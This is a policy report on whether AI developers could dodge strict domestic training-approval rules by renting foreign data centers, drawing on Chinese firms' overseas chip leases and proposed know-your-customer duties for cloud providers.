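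OpenAI would have the easiest start because Stargate UAE is already meant for its use, but it could have trouble getting enough chips. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the site, according to Epoch AI. If these are GB200s, a year's allowance is equivalent to 253,000 H100s, which is the projected size of the first phase. Reaching 2 million H100 equivalents by early 2028 would take a larger allowance or much more powerful chips.

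Most developers would not want to delay a training run for as long as it takes to build a new site. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. At Nusajaya, workers began clearing land in June 2023, the first two buildings were running by the end of 2024, and the site took nearly two more years to reach its present size. Another data center in the UAE, at Ajman, is more than a year late. A legislature that saw a developer building abroad to escape its rule would have time to amend the rule before the site opened, but it would have much less warning if the developer rented a cluster that was already running.

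Building a new site also costs far more than renting a cluster for a single run. Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, so the example's 130-megawatt cluster would cost about $5 billion, seven times three months' rent. Building makes sense only for a developer that expects to use the site for years. With cooling, the cluster would need roughly 190 megawatts from the local grid or its own power plant, assuming the 40% overhead Epoch AI uses for most sites not run by the largest cloud companies.

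### Data, staff and security

Moving the model is easy by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The developer could copy it home over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour, and a model ten times as large would take about four and a half hours. Training data takes longer to send. Fifty trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 200 terabytes, which would take roughly two days on the same connection. A developer that trains on large amounts of video might have 10 petabytes, which would take three months at that speed but nine days at 100 gigabits per second. The developer could also ship the data on disks.

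Most of the developer's staff could stay where they are. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but all the data centers that Epoch AI lists for it are in the United States. Researchers start jobs, monitor them and change settings over a network. The distance between California and Johor matters little because the communication that needs to be fast is between chips inside the data center.

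Some people have to be on site to replace failed parts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 160,000 chips would have an interruption about every 20 minutes. Software can restart the run automatically, but the developer would depend on the data center operator for repairs, since the operator normally provides the technicians. Inexperienced technicians could lower utilization and raise the cost.

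Security is a more serious obstacle. The weights would sit in the cluster's memory and storage for months, along with much of the code and training data. A technician with physical access, one of the operator's administrators, or the host government could try to copy them. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data while they process it, which makes theft harder, but encryption does not help if the operator cuts off access or the host government closes the site. A developer can reduce these risks by using its own guards and locked cages or by choosing an American operator, though each option makes the run more expensive or more exposed to orders from the US government.

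The developer would also face political risk from two governments. The host could change its policy, ration electricity or decide that good relations with the United States matter more than one customer. The United States could restrict chip exports to the site. A developer that moved a run against its government's wishes would risk its government contracts and its other dealings with regulators at home to avoid one approval process. The price of a chip-hour doesn't include these risks, and for a large American company the resulting losses could easily exceed the $200–300 million premium.

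### Moving only the final run

A developer does not need to move all of its research abroad. The final training run, which produces the released model, comes after a long series of smaller experiments. Developers also spend compute on generating synthetic data and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated what share of research and development compute spending went to final training runs at the three companies with enough public information. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from filings for stock market listings in Hong Kong. They then estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars with the formula above.

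| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Period | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

These estimates are quite uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, and without it the final runs' share for the company falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than training the models they released.

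This makes offshoring much easier under a rule with a high threshold. An experiment a hundredth the size of the example run would use 5×10²⁴ FLOP, far below the level that requires approval. The developer could lawfully run all such experiments in the United States and rent a foreign cluster only for the last few months. If its spending resembled OpenAI's in 2024, it would move about a tenth of its research compute abroad. It would also have to move the training of any large unreleased models, since those runs could exceed the threshold too.

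A threshold as low as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's 10²⁵ operations would probably force a developer to move much more than its final training run. About 3,200 H100s can reach that threshold in 90 days, and many experiments at a leading lab are likely to be that large. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. That half, about 870,000 H100 equivalents, is more than the entire Nusajaya site can provide.

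The way a rule counts compute also affects how much of the work a developer must move abroad. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and later training in a model's final run, as the FRONTIER Act would in deciding which models it covers. Under an approval rule that counted this way, a developer could not safely pre-train a model abroad and finish it at home, because the American work would add to a total already above the threshold. The developer would have to complete the model abroad, including reinforcement learning, and make every substantial update there too.

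Keeping the experiments at home makes it harder for a developer to avoid attention, because a regulator could learn from the developer's American staff and records that it was preparing a large run, and ask where the run would take place.

### The claim that strict rules drive training abroad

People who disagree about regulation often share the belief that strict rules will push AI development to other countries. OpenAI warned of "regulatory arbitrage" to argue against heavy rules at home, while others conclude that rules have to be international. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who warn that "a single loophole, weak link, or rogue defector" could start a regulatory race to the bottom.

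Abungu and colleagues argue that countries such as India and Singapore could become important sites for training. They point out that cloud computing lets a developer use machines anywhere, and that many countries in the global south have cheap land and governments willing to offer tax breaks to attract investment. The costs calculated above strengthen their argument, since moving a run would add little to a leading developer's budget. The developer could also keep nearly all of its staff and most of its experiments at home. If an approval process took six months, a developer in a close race might pay a few hundred million dollars to avoid it.

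Large AI data centers have spread beyond the richest countries, as the paper predicted. According to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, Johor had no data centers and little foreign investment a few years ago. It now has one of the largest AI sites in the world. But the number of places that could host a frontier run has not grown in the same way. In 2023, Abungu and colleagues used 10 megawatts as the minimum size for a data center that could train the most capable models, and cited an estimate that 325 to 1,400 data centers were at least that large. The run in the example needs at least 13 times as much power, and few known sites abroad have that much.

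A company may build a data center abroad for reasons other than escaping rules at home. Nikkei Asia reports that Johor attracts American and Chinese technology companies because it is close to Singapore. Difficulties building in the United States also give companies reason to look abroad. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's American Stargate sites face problems with financing and equipment, local opposition in Michigan, and a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio. As quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*, OpenAI says it developed Stargate UAE "in close coordination with the U.S. government", which a company trying to escape American regulation would be unlikely to do.

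Critics can also point out that the claim assumes the rule doesn't cover foreign training. If it did, the developer would have to move the company itself, or at least the part that trains models, and give up much more than its American data centers. When a company threatens to leave, legislators have good reason to ask for evidence, such as a signed contract for a foreign cluster.

A strict American rule could also shift the frontier abroad without any American developer moving, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Foreign companies would keep training while American ones waited for approval, and they might need less compute to catch up if they could learn from published research or from the outputs of American models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data. A company that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax appears to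 do so, but Z.ai does not, so they consider the evidence inconclusive. A rule covering Americans abroad would not slow foreign competitors and might make this problem worse.

No American developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model in a foreign data center. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* describes Stargate UAE as OpenAI's first large-scale project outside the United States. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of data centers, every operating site with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's AI division as a named user is in the United States.

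This record is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict rule. Companies often do not disclose where they train, and no American developer has yet faced a rule strict enough to justify moving its training abroad. Until recently, foreign sites were also too small. In December 2024, Nusajaya had only 34,000 H100 equivalents, which would have taken more than a year to complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Once the first phase of Stargate UAE is running, OpenAI could complete that run there in about two months if it devoted the whole site to it and the American government did not intervene.

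## Chinese developers' use of overseas data centers

Leading Chinese AI companies have reportedly trained models in foreign data centers because of American rules that restrict chip sales, not training. No American developer has publicly moved training abroad because of a government rule. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the Chinese companies wanted to escape safety duties in China. Their experience is good evidence of how training can move abroad, how quickly and at what price, but weaker evidence that a safety rule would make a developer move.

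### Access to Nvidia chips

Since November 2023, a seller of advanced chips has needed an American export license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese company therefore could not get around the American ban on advanced chip sales by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. But until the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips from someone else.

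The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The article, which The Irish Times published as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), bases this on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Neither company responded to questions. Tanna (2025), in *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips*, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

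The same two people linked the move to chip controls. They said training abroad had increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. An unnamed data center operator in Singapore called the location "an obvious choice" for companies that needed the best chips.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, loosened them in one respect. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. The change did not cover the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB200, so a Chinese company that wanted those chips still had to use them abroad.

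### How the leases work

In the usual arrangement, a non-Chinese company buys the chips and runs the data center, and a Chinese company leases them. The chips stay abroad, and the Chinese company brings the trained model's weights back to China. Bloomberg (2026) reports that two Chinese firms instead got chips into China, at a Shanghai site with links to the founder of Megaspeed, Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

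The most detailed account of a lease comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells it step by step:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company that builds servers.
2. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company.
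3. INF Tech signed a contract with Indosat.
4. Indosat bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. They held 2,304 GB200 chips.
5. By October 2025 the racks were in Jakarta for INF Tech to use.

Lawyers considered the deal legal because neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the American trade blacklist. However, according to PC Gamer, a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over claims that it worked on military supercomputers.

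Unnamed sources described how the deal came together and claimed that Indosat had a customer before it bought anything. The companies' on-the-record comments are more general. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers face the same rules.

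Indosat took little commercial risk if it did sign the customer first, because such a lease can pay for the chips. For example, the Tokyo cloud company Datasection bought 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million for a site in Osaka, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The customer's payments would cover the price of the chips in about two years, before electricity and other running costs.

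### The hard drives

The Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data, trained a model and went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

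They had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. They carried the drives by hand because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. At about 100 megabits per second, transferring 80 terabytes would take 74 days. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take about 18 hours, so an American developer with a fast connection could send the data over the internet instead.

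The company also took steps to attract less attention. It had first used the data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, after Nvidia and its vendors began auditing chip users more strictly, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. On the 2025 trip, the engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs.

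The Malaysian entity is the best-documented part of the story because Huang and Lin cite a corporate registry document for it. Their account of the journey, the servers and the reasons for the change of entity comes from unnamed people involved. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Even if renting was legal, the companies had reason to keep it secret because they could not be sure how American officials would treat it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned American companies to prevent customers from using their chips to train Chinese AI models. Huang and Lin found that the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user made it unclear whether anyone was breaking American rules.

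### Larger contracts

Later reports describe much larger clusters. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), and Aivres was again the supplier. These figures come from unnamed sources and describe a plan. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), Aolani said it was operating about $100 million of hardware, which is at most about 4% of the planned equipment by value.

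After the Osaka deal, Datasection signed a second three-year contract, worth $800 million, for a site in Sydney. The customer behind its contracts is reportedly Tencent, which owns WeChat. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech, one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for much of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, and people familiar with the matter identified it as Tencent, acting through a third party. Datasection has announced its purchases, but only unnamed sources connect them to Tencent. Asked about the connection, Datasection's chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable.

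The next table compares these clusters with the American developer's run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes that utilization is 40%, that every Blackwell chip is a GB200, and that each server in the hard-drive story held eight H100s.

| Cluster | Chips | Main basis for the Chinese customer's role | Days for 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | 2,400 (assumed) | People involved; registry document | 6,100 |
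| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | Journal investigation; company comments | 2,500 |
| Tencent, Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 | Unnamed sources | 390 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | Unnamed sources | 160 |

Only the ByteDance cluster could finish the run within the practical limit of about nine months, and only if Aolani installed all of it on one fast network. INF Tech's cluster would take about seven years. The two smallest clusters would be useful for modest models or experiments.

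The location of a training run can stay in dispute even after the developer has released the model. In 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. OODA Loop reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, wrote on social media that Moonshot had trained K3 at a data center in Thailand. It also cites three unnamed people who said the training used Blackwell chips. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Bloomberg's sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denies that they were H200s but does not deny supplying Moonshot. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used several clusters. A regulator whose authority depended on where a run took place would need much better evidence than these reports.

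Some Chinese projects abroad are publicly known. Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok infrastructure project in 2026 (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026), and Alibaba Cloud opened its sixth data center in Malaysia in November (ServerNews, *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии*, 2026). But Chinese companies also use data centers in the region to serve customers there, so these projects do not show where they train their models.

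The companies' reaction to the November 2026 restrictions is better evidence that they depended on foreign compute. Reuters reported in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half its budget for buying and renting them. Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The budget figures come from unnamed sources, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said publicly that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

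### What stayed in China

Some leading Chinese models were trained without foreign data centers. DeepSeek trained its models in China on a large cluster of Nvidia chips it had built up before the American bans took effect, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Irish Times. Huawei had engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help it use Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made chips.

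Chinese companies also increasingly used domestic chips at home to run finished models. China had plenty of buildings and electricity for this. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, against about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific. These totals include non-AI data centers, but they support the view that Chinese companies went abroad for chips, not space.

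Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese data rules bar the country's technology companies from moving private data abroad. A company that customizes a model with a Chinese client's data, such as a bank's, therefore has to do that training in China. It could still train the general model in Malaysia and then bring the weights back to China to customize them.

This limit on sending private data abroad would do little to stop the American developer, even if the United States copied it, because much of the data for a general-purpose model is public. The developer would also have to divide its work differently, since an approval rule that counted all training compute would keep it from finishing the model at home.

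### Comparison with the American developer

The Chinese leases suggest that a foreign data center would readily accept an American customer. Operators in Malaysia and Indonesia reportedly served Chinese companies even though American officials disliked it. An American developer would be a safer customer, since it could buy the same chips legally and would not need a local shell company to get past a chip seller's audit. The American developer might have to compete with Chinese customers for space. Huang and Lin describe a Beijing company that took over a lease for 200 servers in Malaysia, which the data center had set aside for an American cloud company.

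The move could also be quick if chips were available. Datasection agreed to buy its first 5,000 B200s in July, and servers began to arrive in August. An order for the 64,000 GB200s in the example would be much harder to fill during a shortage.

Datasection's Osaka contract comes to about $3.09 per chip-hour if the customer has all 5,000 chips for three years. That is within the range of prices reported for B200s in 2026, so there is no obvious premium for training abroad, though Tencent may have paid more if an intermediary took a share. The length of the contract matters more than the hourly price. At the same rate, 64,000 chips would cost about $5.2 billion over three years, compared with roughly $0.4 billion for the 90 days the developer needs. An owner that buys chips for one customer will probably want a long commitment, so the developer would have to find other uses for the cluster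 after the 90 days or sublet it.

The comparison between Chinese developers and an American developer training abroad is weakest on the role of the home government. The engineers who flew back to Beijing with a finished model were not avoiding Chinese rules, and China wants its companies to have better models. An American developer's executives would be avoiding their own government's rule. Its staff could report the run to American officials, who could question the people directing it. A Malaysian shell company can make it harder for Nvidia to identify a Chinese customer, but it would give little protection to American managers directing the run from California.

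Export controls limited everything Chinese companies did with advanced chips, including experiments, so they had reason to rent abroad continuously. An American developer avoiding training-stage rules could keep its experiments at home and go abroad only for runs above the threshold. It would need a larger cluster than most of those in the reports about Chinese companies, but for less time.

The United States was slow to restrict the Chinese leases. The company in the hard-drive story was already training in Malaysia in July 2024, more than two years before the November 2026 restrictions. The delay was partly a policy choice, because the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that could have limited such leases. Once the government acted, the data centers' finances were affected within weeks. Lenders delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese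 clients, according to Yicai Global. An American developer could not count on a two-year delay, but it would need only a few months to finish a training run.

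## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

A government that wants to act on a training run abroad may have only a few months to learn about it, but the company renting out the chips is involved from the start. A *know-your-customer (KYC) duty* requires a cloud provider to identify its customers and, in some versions, to report their large training jobs. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024, but only for foreign customers of American cloud providers. The proposal would not have covered an American developer, whether it trained abroad or at home.

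### How a cloud KYC scheme works

Banks have long had to verify their clients' identities to prevent money laundering, and know-your-customer schemes for cloud providers use the same method. The provider first collects the customer's name, address, contact information and payment details and checks them against documents or other records. This step is easy for a frontier training run, because a customer renting, say, 64,000 chips would not be anonymous to the provider.

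It is harder to identify the *beneficial owner*, the person who controls a company or owns a large share of it, even if someone else signs the contract. In the hard-drive story, a provider that checked only the Malaysian entity's directors would have recorded a Malaysian customer. To find the link to Beijing, it would have had to trace who owned or controlled the entity's offshore parent.

Next, the provider has to notice that a customer is training a large model, and its billing records give a first indication. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training takes about 13,000 H100s at their full rated speed, or about 32,000 at 40% utilization. Nearly all customers rent fewer than that, so the provider can ignore them.

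Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably tell training from other work by using billing records and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. But without seeing a customer's code and data, a provider could not tell what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

A developer could try to hide the size of a training run by splitting it up, for example by pre-training a model on one cloud and doing the reinforcement learning on another, so that neither provider saw the total compute. For this reason, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want providers to work with each other and with the government to prevent evasion.

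Finally, the provider reports the run to a government agency and, if the law requires it, refuses or suspends service. A report alone does not stop a run, so to enforce the approval rule in the example, a government could tell providers to ask for proof of approval before starting any job of 5×10²⁶ FLOP or more. The provider would not have to judge whether the model was safe, which it lacks the information and expertise to do.

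### The proposed rule of January 2024

The American scheme began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving to other servers before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

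President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended know-your-customer duties to AI training in 2023. Section 4.2(c) told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department combined this order and the earlier Executive Order 13984 in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

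| Term | Meaning in the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| American provider | Any US person that offers cloud infrastructure. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States |
| Foreign reseller | A foreign person that opens an account with an American provider and rents the capacity to others |
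| Foreign customer | A customer that is not a US person |
| Reportable model | A model that could aid or automate cyberattacks and has the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", or other features of concern |

The department left the exact technical test for a reportable model to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional test of more than 10²⁶ operations on a large cluster in a single data center.

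The proposal would have required providers to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its foreign beneficial owners before opening an account. Beneficial owners were individuals who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Providers would also have had to keep their records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify their procedures to the department every year.

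A separate duty would have required the provider to report a covered training transaction within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would have identified the foreign customer, estimated the number of operations in the run, and given the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures for protecting the weights. The rule treated awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider could not have escaped this duty by avoiding the facts. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the report could have taken 30 days to reach the department, which is a third of a 90-day run.

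The penalties were large enough to matter even to the biggest cloud companies. A civil fine could have reached twice the value of the transaction, so a provider that failed to report a $1 billion training run could have owed $2 billion. Individuals who willfully violated the rule could have faced up to 20 years in prison.

The proposed know-your-customer rule gave the government little power to stop a training run. The Secretary of Commerce could have restricted foreign accounts only after finding that a foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, used American clouds for malicious cyber activity. Providers would then have had at least 180 days to comply, enough time for a 90-day run to finish.

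The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and the rule apparently never took effect. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The basic identity checks rest on an order he issued in 2021, so the department could probably still finalize that part of the rule.

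### Which customers and clouds the proposal covered

The table shows how the proposal would have treated each combination of customer and cloud.

| | American cloud | Foreign cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer | Covered: the provider verifies the customer and reports large training runs | Not covered, unless the cloud resells an American provider's capacity |
| American customer | Not covered: the rule exempts US persons | Not covered |

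The proposal would have applied to a Chinese company renting chips from Amazon in Virginia. It would not have covered the American developer in the example, because the developer's provider is foreign. Even an American provider could have stopped its checks once it had confirmed that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal would also have missed many Chinese leases in Southeast Asia and Japan, because companies such as Indosat and Datasection are foreign and rent out chips they own.

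An American cloud company that offers capacity in its own data center in Malaysia, directly or through a foreign branch, is still an American provider. It would have had to report a Saudi customer's large training run there, but not an American customer's.

The rule may not apply when an American cloud company operates through a foreign subsidiary. Several commenters on an earlier notice argued that the 2021 order did not cover foreign subsidiaries. The department agreed and wrote that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not an American provider. Oracle's site at Batam in Indonesia could therefore be inside or outside the rule, depending on which Oracle company offered the service. A subsidiary that only resold its parent's capacity would count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to make it verify customers and report training runs.

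Whether an American cloud provider would have to report a training run can depend on which of the developer's companies signs the contract. Suppose an American developer sets up an Emirati company to do the training. That company is a foreign customer because it is organized under foreign law, so an American provider renting to it would have to verify it and report the run. The same provider would report nothing if the American parent signed the contract. The developer could avoid the report by signing in its own name, or by having the subsidiary rent from a foreign cloud such as G42's.

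A foreign developer could rent through a new Delaware company, which would count as a US person. The provider would still have to look for foreign beneficial owners and report any training run it knew the company was doing for a foreign person. But the 25% ownership test counts only individuals. If the foreign parent had thousands of small shareholders, none would meet the test, and the provider would have to work out who exercised substantial control.

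### KYC as a condition of buying chips

A government can also impose KYC on a foreign cloud by making it a condition of selling the cloud its chips. The Commerce Department did this in its January 2026 rule on exports of H200-class chips to China, which it published in the Federal Register (2026). An exporter that wants case-by-case review, instead of a likely refusal, has to give the department information about how the buyer will control access to the chips:

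- a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for preventing remote use by military users, companies on American blacklists and other prohibited parties;
- a list of intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- a description of the physical security at the site.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not listed in the license application, unless the department authorizes it. The buyer may not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

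These conditions apply to Chinese cloud companies, which the 2024 proposal would have covered only as resellers of American capacity. Unlike the proposal, they also control what happens to a model after training. But the department relies heavily on buyers' promises. Egan and Heim warn that a seller cannot take back a chip or control its use after export, so the department's main threat against a buyer that breaks its promises is to refuse future licenses.

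The 2026 conditions would have almost no effect on the American developer. They apply to chips going to China and Macau, where it would be unlikely to train, and the list of remote users would include an American company only if it or its parent were located in one of the eight listed places. The November 2026 rule on remote access also depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a license for chips going elsewhere, such as the Gulf, could carry different terms and require the buyer to report every run above a threshold, whatever the customer's nationality.

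### Proposals for a wider scheme

Egan and Heim made their proposal with both Chinese access to chips and domestic safety in mind. They recommend that the government:

1. set a threshold in total operations and revise it regularly;
2. require providers to keep records, look for fraud and report customers that match a government profile of high-risk users;
3. build up staff in the Commerce Department to design the scheme with industry and enforce it;
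4. persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds, partly because Chinese customers would turn to other suppliers. They argue that cloud access is easier to control than chip exports because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They also expect the scheme to help with domestic safety rules, since the provider would be a natural place to check whether developers were complying with a rule that applied above a compute threshold.

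Heim and colleagues would have American providers identify and keep records on domestic as well as foreign customers above the threshold. Providers would also help protect models from theft, verify some of what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, enforce the rules by withholding compute. In one of their examples, a provider restricts access for a developer that lacks a required license, which is very close to what enforcing an approval rule would require.

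The scheme would also apply to companies that supply their own compute, so a developer could not avoid it by calling its use internal. Otherwise, a company such as Google or Meta could train on its own chips with no outside provider to report it.

### Objections to the 2024 proposal

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on businesses, users' privacy and American national security. The privacy objection is partly about Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking. The department therefore expected providers to collect basic information from every prospective customer, but to verify only the foreign ones.

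The department had tried to limit this burden in the proposal. It believed many providers already collected the information, and it left out a requirement for national identification numbers because comments on an earlier notice persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Egan and Heim have a better answer for AI training, which is that a provider already knows how much compute each customer uses and so could identify large users without inspecting their data. Reporting these users to the government would still reveal something about their plans, but only for companies above the threshold.

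The department estimated that a provider would need 80 hours to design its identification procedures, at a cost of about $9,400, and 20 minutes to check each new account, at a cost of $39. It estimated that each training report would take 20 minutes on average. These figures look optimistic, since tracing the owners of an offshore holding company can take far longer. The department did not know how many companies the rule would affect and gave a range of 25 to 1,837.

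The strongest form of the cost objection is that the rule covered too much. It began as a measure against hackers, so it included ordinary web services such as content delivery networks and proxy servers. A scheme limited to frontier training would be much smaller. Epoch AI projects only about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so even a slow, careful check of each one would cost little compared with the training run.

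Other critics doubted the rule would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supports the goal of stopping foreign hackers but argues that the proposed solutions would be ineffective. Some earlier comments to the department predicted that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. This objection has less force for AI training. A hacker may need one server for a few days, while a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips for months. A shell company can hide the developer's identity, but hiding a very large run would be much harder.

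The department also heard that foreign customers might switch to foreign cloud providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but wanted the department to delay the AI monitoring until it had convinced allies to adopt complementary rules. Egan and Heim agree that allied rules are essential in the long run, but think a purely American scheme would still have broad influence because the United States supplies so much cloud compute.

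Chips were so scarce in 2026 that a foreign customer that disliked the reporting duty would have had trouble finding a large cluster elsewhere. Waiting for allies would therefore have had a drawback and perhaps little benefit. The risk of losing customers would grow as foreign clouds expanded. It would also be greater if the scheme enforced an approval rule, because a developer would go to much more trouble to avoid a refusal than to avoid a report.

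### How to close the gap

The first change would remove the exemption for US persons when a training run is above the threshold. American providers would then have to report the developer in the example whether it trained in Oregon or in a provider's own data center in Malaysia. The rule would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries that American providers control, or a provider could avoid the duty by offering the service through a Malaysian subsidiary.

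Congress would probably have to pass a law to remove the exemption. The 2024 proposal relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president respond to foreign threats by regulating transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. When one American company rents computers in Oregon from another, there is usually no such interest.

To enforce an approval rule, the law would also have to make the provider confirm the regulator's approval before supplying the chips, because a report 15 days after the transaction could arrive when the run was under way. The regulator would have to add up each developer's use across different clouds, and developers with their own clusters would need to report directly.

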